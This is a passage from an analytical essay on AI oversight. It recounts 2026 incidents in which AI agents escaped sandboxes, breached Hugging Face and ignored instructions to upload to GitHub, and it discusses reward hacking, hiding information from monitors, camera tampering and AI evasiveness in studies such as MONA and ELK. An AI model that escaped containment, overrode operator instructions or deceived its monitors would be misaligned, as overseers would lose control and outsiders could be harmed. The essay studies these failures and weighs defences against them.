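After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed its rules for responding to alerts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

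This rule reduces how much people have to understand. In June, staff saw an alert about the agents but let the run continue. Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to stop. Staff only need to know whether the alert is a false alarm and can work out the model's aim later.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying recorded activity from that attack. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. However, OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it improved the system. The September incident, in which a model got online through the DNS gap, is a better test because it was new. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the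 alert three minutes later.

These results don't show how well the system would detect a model that tried hard to look innocent, and they don't cover ordinary use outside the company. Rogero cites a study in which the group Transluce examined records of people's coding sessions with AI. Models often lied about having succeeded or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained severe cases. A user who believes a model's false claim of success has no reason to look for the failure.

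Other failures may take a long time to become apparent. Christiano lists actions whose bad consequences people could not recognise for many years, by which time the world might be too complicated for them to judge. OpenAI has warned that AI systems that improve themselves without enough safeguards could advance faster than people can understand or supervise them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

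### Whether repairs cover the next variant

OpenAI's repairs after the July crash and General Reasoning's removal of answers from its coding tasks both failed this test. In each case, people understood the first route well enough to close it, but the repair didn't close the second.

A repair can also appear to work because people test it only in situations where it succeeds. Rogero describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so anyone who tested only the chats would have thought the problem was solved.

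Another repair was more successful. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still hack, but doing so doesn't teach it to disobey instructions. The method is meant to stop hacking from leading to other bad behaviour, so developers don't need to know which hack the model will use. But researchers have little understanding of why it works and have found gaps in it, and its developers recommend combining it with other protections.

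The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar distinction in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. He argued that learning from deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that a developer who keeps patching each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI had called the July failures novel, but Mowshowitz denied that they were unexpected. Both descriptions can be right, because safety writers had long predicted that AI systems would work around restrictions to finish a task, while OpenAI's tests had missed the specific ways this model did so.

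OpenAI went beyond individual patches by training the model to remember instructions and monitoring whole sessions. The replay is still limited evidence that this repair generalises. OpenAI notes that the reconstructed situations were imperfect and that the model might not attempt the same misbehaviour again.

OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks since it began restoring access. It published this on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The report covered staff use of a model, while the attack came from evaluation runs with some safeguards switched off. The repair may well have worked where OpenAI applied it, but it had not protected its evaluations as well.

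### Four conditions

People can rely on understanding AI strategies afterwards if four conditions hold:

- *Detection:* somebody notices the failure.
- *Survivability:* people can recover from the damage and try again.
- *Understanding in time:* people learn enough to act before the failure recurs or the damage becomes permanent.
- *Repairs that generalise:* the repair stops similar strategies as well as the one people saw.

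If each of the four conditions has an independent 90 percent chance of holding for a particular failure, the chance that all four hold is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent.

Survivability matters most, because it gives people more chances to meet the other three. Suppose a monitor has a 20 percent chance of catching a certain failure each time it happens, independently of the other times. On average, the monitor first catches the failure on its fifth occurrence. After ten occurrences, the chance that it has caught at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If each occurrence wastes an afternoon's work, developers can tolerate this monitor. If the first occurrence is irreversible, catching a later one is too late, and there is an 80 percent chance that the monitor misses the first.

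Fast detection can sometimes make a failure survivable, as the replay of the Hugging Face attack suggests. But this works only if there is a delay between the first visible sign and the irreversible step.

### The same strategy in a test and in a live system

How survivable a failure is depends heavily on the setting, as a case in OpenAI's July account shows. During an internal evaluation, a model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to adjust the learning rate during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest instructions asked for submissions on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest instructions. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then used that weakness to upload the result.

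Suppose the model had been able to reach only a sealed copy of GitHub on one of OpenAI's own machines. It follows the same strategy and uploads the same result. Staff read the log afterwards, see which instruction the model ignored, fix the weakness and delete the copy. If the fix is too narrow and the model finds another weakness, the next upload also goes to a sealed copy, so staff can be wrong several times without harming anyone outside the company.

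In the real case, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, and its staff could explain the strategy just as well as in the imaginary case. But other contestants had already read the submission, and OpenAI could not undo that. Six later record-breaking submissions cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest.

The upload contained a useful training method, so the damage was small. If the model had uploaded medical records, closing the submission would not have restored the patients' privacy. The same strategy would have been just as easy to understand afterwards, but the people responsible would have needed to block it beforehand.

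The harm a model can do depends on which systems it can reach, even in what its developers call a test. The real upload and the Hugging Face attack both came from evaluations. A test environment protects outsiders only while its barriers hold, so developers who want to learn from failures there must foresee at least one class of failure, in which a model gets out.

### From July to September 2026

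In July OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It recommended releasing a model to a few users first, watching it closely and being ready to withdraw it. This approach doesn't require people to foresee every strategy, as long as they notice and understand failures while access is still limited.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began requiring more evidence before letting models proceed. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

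In September OpenAI wrote that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress. It had introduced an alignment evaluation that its Astra model had to pass before more staff could use the model. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asked for a similar change in public policy, from relying mainly on accountability after harm occurs to preventing it.

On 29 September OpenAI proposed guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training the most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should check training data, contain models, monitor them live and store records where agents can't alter them. Ideally, the documentation for a training run would amount to a safety case. OpenAI described this as an "aspirational north star", so it was not yet a requirement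 for every run. The guidelines did not cover the use of models after training.

### What a safety case is and which claim it relies on

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents it as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) add that the argument has to be defensible, so critics must be able to examine and challenge it.

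A simple safety case for a training run might claim that the run will not affect any computer outside the company. Two further claims could support this. The first is that the training machines have no internet connection, with network records and failed escape attempts as evidence. The second is that staff would stop an escaped model before it did damage, with timed drills as evidence. A reviewer who finds an unrecorded connection has refuted the first supporting claim and can ask whether the second is enough by itself.

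A safety case relies mainly on the anticipation claim, applied to classes of failure. Somebody has to think of a kind of harm before anyone can argue that the system won't cause it. The imaginary case above doesn't consider agents secretly exchanging messages inside the company, so it would give no protection against this, however strong its evidence about the internet. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a similar requirement that Anthropic had for certain models in 2025. The company would first identify the most relevant risks from models with misaligned goals and then explain how it had reduced them.

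A safety case doesn't have to predict the specific strategies an AI might use. For example, if the machines running the AI really have no internet connection, the argument covers online strategies that nobody has imagined. Reviewers have to understand the argument and the safeguards, but they may never see the strategy the AI would have used.

OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI may not be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. People who assess aircraft have learned from decades of accident investigations what kinds of failure to look for. AI developers have far less of this experience, and what they have may not apply to the next model. Learning from failures is therefore one of the best ways to make a safety case more complete, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that has never occurred.

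In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but worries about their reliance on lists. He doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The guidelines do include a section on whether the account of remaining risks is complete, though completeness is hard to prove.

They also provide for "pre-mortems", in which staff who disagree with a plan record beforehand how it might go wrong, and for investigations after incidents. OpenAI could compare the pre-mortems with the investigations to measure how many failures its staff had foreseen and how many of their warnings were false alarms.

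### Changes after September

By 18 November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The last test covers a kind of failure OpenAI learned about from the message boards before the Hugging Face attack.

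OpenAI still relies on learning from failures and uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may limit the damage or alert staff. It has also added more checks before each step, when people can still refuse to proceed.

By 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had gone further and proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They said developers should prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each set threshold. In their view, even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They suggested that the criteria for crossing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found monitoring harder as abilities increase.

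The proposed thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

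## Reviewing plans before action and limiting what an AI can do

A developer who can't foresee an AI's strategy, and can't safely wait to learn about it from the damage, has two options. She can have someone examine what the AI proposes before it takes effect, or limit what the AI can do, whatever it proposes. Reviewers must judge a strategy without the help of knowing how it turned out. Setting limits doesn't require anyone to understand the strategy, but someone has to decide what to limit.

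Review has a weakness, because an AI rewarded for approval may learn to win it without deserving it. Dharna and colleagues warn that training on human feedback makes the evaluator the target of optimisation, so an agent can learn to trick its evaluator instead of learning the skill. Researchers at Google DeepMind have designed a training method that removes part of this incentive.

### How MONA works

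The method's name, MONA, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim it at reward hacks that take several steps, such as interfering with a sensor now in order to profit from it later. Training works like this:

1. The agent takes one step, such as moving a box or writing a set of tests.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, judges how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. She doesn't see what happens next.
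3. The training algorithm reinforces the step according to her approval, plus any reward that the step earns immediately.
4. The agent takes its next step, and the overseer judges that one separately.

The difference from ordinary reinforcement learning lies in what the agent learns to maximise at each step:

- *Ordinary training:* reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps.
- *MONA:* reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

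The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because later rewards never flow back to earlier steps. Any long-term planning has to come from the overseer.

Camera Dropbox, one of the test environments, shows why this matters. An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points for every step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box. If the intended route takes 6 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 15, the first earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 points and the second earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the push that blocks the camera loses 0.01 points and earns no approval, because it doesn't help to deliver one box. The extra point comes later, and training doesn't credit it to that push.

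The overseer only has to see no use in the move, whether or not she suspects tampering. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about an agent that could disguise malicious code to get it past a scanner. Disguising the code would earn no extra approval, even if the overseer had never thought of it. MONA therefore works without the anticipation claim, at least against hacks of this kind.

During MONA training, the overseer judges the agent's step without knowing its result, as she would before the agent acted, although the agent may already have taken the step. Her judgements shape which strategies the agent learns but don't veto individual actions.

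### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, and gave both methods the same rewards for each step.

| Task | What the agent learned with ordinary training | What it learned with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass | Better programs, despite a lower measured reward |
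| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | To hint at nationality in the rewritten text | To decide without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole | To block the camera and score twice | To deliver one box |

The loan task would have been hard for a human reviewer. In the invented data, nationality always matched the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training avoided the penalty but described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Someone reading a single summary would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers exposed the hack by changing only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's performance then fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly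 changed.

The researchers also accidentally ran a version that rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent with ordinary training still hid the information, so it had not learned to do so from the penalty.

In the programming task, agents trained with MONA also tried multi-step hacks, but training didn't reinforce them. The evidence is limited because the researchers built the environments so that hacks would appear, and the two tasks with language models had only two steps each. They also had to tell the programming model to write bad solutions at first, because it was already too good for training to improve it much.

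### Why the overseer shouldn't see the result

The hacking came back in the loan task when Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer check how a step turned out before approving it. A fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and its score determined the approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed copy responded to the tone.

An overseer who bases her approval on results rewards whatever produces good-looking results, including methods she would have rejected. The same can happen if she relies on a better forecaster than herself. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that she consults a prediction market. The traders notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and have no reason to mention why, so she approves the hack without knowing about it.

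Knowing the outcome usually makes a strategy easier to understand, so MONA gives up some understanding in return for a weaker incentive to deceive.

### What MONA gives up

An overseer can approve only steps whose value she can see, so the agent she oversees loses good strategies that nobody understands along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because its purpose surprised people.

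The loss is limited because the overseer can approve steps she wouldn't have thought of herself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if her approval measures how well an expert would do after each step, then with perfect training the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better by finding a step that the expert would have overlooked but the overseer recognises as an improvement.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognises the test questions and returns stored answers. A developer can divide the work into steps small enough to judge, but reviewing 1,000 steps at a minute each would take a person almost 17 hours. Even then, the review can't rule out every hack, because an agent may stumble on the first half of one if that step looks useful for some other reason.

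Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose hacks people can no longer detect. They don't recommend it for current systems, for which they would try better monitoring first.

Follow-up work has begun to test MONA with a less reliable overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) first checked the published data for neural networks. With ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5 percent of cases. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent still never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

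This is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. His runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most configurations only once. The learned overseer also relied on a model that predicted how likely each step was to lead to hacking. Somebody therefore had to know what the hack looked like, so the method still needed some of the foresight that MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

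### What a reviewer has to understand

MONA's overseer has to see why each step helps, but in some cases a reviewer could manage with much less understanding. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show for each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

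Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some keep the diamond safe. In others, the diamond disappears, but the video looks the same because something has tampered with the camera or replaced the diamond with a fake.

To predict the video correctly after tampering, the AI must have represented in some form that the camera would stop showing the real room. A reviewer could therefore ask whether the diamond will still be there. If the true answer is no, she can reject the plan without knowing how the tampering works or having foreseen that method of theft.

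She has to think of the question, though, because a true answer about the diamond won't reveal that the plan also injures a guard.

### Whether she can trust the answer

The main objection is that the answer also comes from an AI system and could be wrong in just the cases that matter. Christiano and colleagues consider training a "reporter", an addition to the AI that answers questions about what the AI predicts. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer, such as simple plans and clumsy tampering.

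Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates the AI's own prediction about the diamond into words. The other works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and then the second reporter wrongly reports that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in labelling the training cases, training may even favour the second reporter, because that reporter reproduces their mistakes.

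An AI can also avoid answering. Dharna and colleagues describe Cicero, a program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy. Its designers tried to keep its messages consistent with its plans, but it sometimes went silent when an honest reply would have revealed that it was about to break an alliance. A cautious reviewer should reject a plan when the AI doesn't answer her.

Honest warnings can fail too, if people don't believe them. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a case in which an AI has evidence that an action is harmful, but the human trusts her earlier opinion and allows the action. The paper recommends making warnings credible, or rare enough to be informative. For example, suppose 5 percent of plans involve tampering and a reporter flags every plan that does. If it also flags 10 percent of the honest plans, about one warning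 in three is right, compared with about five in six if it flags 1 percent of them.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method that doesn't depend on the AI's answers. Researchers would identify the normal reason the AI predicts a diamond on camera, which is that the diamond is there, and then look for predictions that arise in some other way. This could reveal tampering that nobody had imagined, but it would also flag harmless changes, which people would still have to distinguish from tampering.

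### Permissions and safety margins

Unlike plan review, limits apply to every strategy, including those nobody has examined. The simplest limits are restricted permissions. For example, a developer who prevents an agent from permanently deleting files doesn't need to predict why it might try. Such limits also cap the damage, which helps make failures survivable, one of the conditions for learning from them.

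Farquhar and colleagues describe a version for data centres, in which an agent may act freely within a "safe envelope" of conditions. They think this suits settings where people know which actions are risky. In the wider world there are usually many ways to reach the same result, so it is hard to define an envelope that excludes all the harmful ones and still lets the agent work.

Engineers often add a safety margin. If they expect a bridge to carry 100 tonnes, they might build it to hold 300. The margin protects against loads nobody listed, such as heavy snow or a traffic jam, provided the total stays below 300 tonnes, but it doesn't protect against a ship hitting a pillar.

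A safety margin also works less well against a system that searches for weak points. The amount of snow that collects on a bridge's beam doesn't depend on how weak the beam is, but an agent that earns reward for breaking a limit may concentrate on the place where the margin is smallest.

### Proofs that certain outcomes can't occur

For dangerous systems, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees stronger than testing can provide. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while a better theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. Their approach has three parts:

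- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right, or calculates a limit on the chance that it won't.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, so people who understand that code can rely on the proof without understanding the proof itself or the AI's strategy. But they also have to understand the specification and trust the world model. If they misread the specification or the world model is wrong, the proof may not establish what they think it does. The same kinds of gap appeared between what OpenAI's computer-checked mathematics established and what people took it to establish.

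The world model doesn't have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Like a safety margin, the model allows for more possibilities than are likely to happen.

The guarantee weakens over time if the model might be wrong. Suppose the chance that it is wrong is at most *ε* at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues show that a proof covering *n* steps then holds in the real world with a probability of at least

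(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

If *ε* is 0.1 percent, this is about 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. One remedy is to prove safety for a short period and require a new proof before the AI continues. Another is to monitor the system and hand control to a simpler backup when its surroundings stop matching the model.

### Foresight about channels

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such proofs cover a simplified model and not the world. His example is the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars. Its software was guaranteed to run as designed, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor that might stop the program.

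In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time listing the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition supports part of this objection, since it requires the model to include every future effect relevant to safety. Simpler limits have the same problem, because a developer can block only the channels (routes by which the AI can affect something else) that she has thought of.

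So limits still require foresight, but about channels and outcomes instead of strategies. Defenders of limits can reply that a list of channels is much shorter than a list of strategies. A network of 20 machines has 20 × 19 = 380 possible direct connections, counting each direction separately, and an auditor could check them all. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 12 steps could take a trillion different sequences of actions. The list of channels should also be more stable, because it changes when the developer changes the network, while strategies can change with every new model.

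### Testing the reply on the OpenAI incidents

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of this reply. To foresee the strategy, someone at OpenAI would have had to predict that hundreds of agents would organise themselves through a message board and attack another company to learn about a check that didn't exist. It would have been much easier to notice that agents could write to a shared software service that other agents could read. Blocking that channel would have stopped this form of cooperation, whatever the agents wanted to discuss.

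The list would also have been fairly stable. DNS, which looks up internet addresses, is an ordinary network function, so an auditor could have listed it in July, before a model used it to get online in September.

Yet OpenAI left both channels open, so even after its repairs in early July, agents could still write where others could read. A reviewer can check every item on a short list, but a single omission can defeat the limit.

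Physical channels are harder to list. The evolved radio's link to a nearby computer would not have appeared on any network diagram. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about a program may assume that memory keeps whatever the program stores there. If an attacker can disturb the memory, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want to extend verification to sensors, memory and processors.

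Harm can also pass through a channel that the designers left open on purpose. In the loan task, the designers blocked the agent's access to the original application, so only the rewritten text connected the two stages, but its tone could still reveal nationality. Closing that channel would have made the task impossible, so they needed to limit what the text could convey, which is much harder to specify than a list of connections.

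So the reply holds best for networks that people have built and can inspect, and less well for physical effects or for an AI that has to communicate with people to be useful. Each safeguard requires people to anticipate or understand some of what the AI might do, though often only roughly.

| Safeguard | Anticipation needed | Legibility needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a whole plan | Outcome: which harms to look for | Following the steps and knowing why they work | The reviewer misses a harmful effect or rejects a good plan she can't follow |
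| MONA | Outcome: whether each step is likely to help | Knowing why each step helps | The agent hacks in a single step, or approval starts to depend on results |
| Asking about the outcome | Outcome: which questions to ask | Judging the result | The AI gives the answer a person would believe instead of the true one |
| Restricted permissions | Failure class: which channels could carry harm | None for the strategy | The designers omit a channel, or harm passes through a permitted one |
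| Safety margins | Outcome: which quantity to limit, and by how much | None for the strategy | The AI exceeds the margin or causes harm of another kind |
| Proofs | Outcome: every effect relevant to safety | None for the strategy, but people must understand the specification, world model and verifier | The world model is wrong, or the specification omits a harm |
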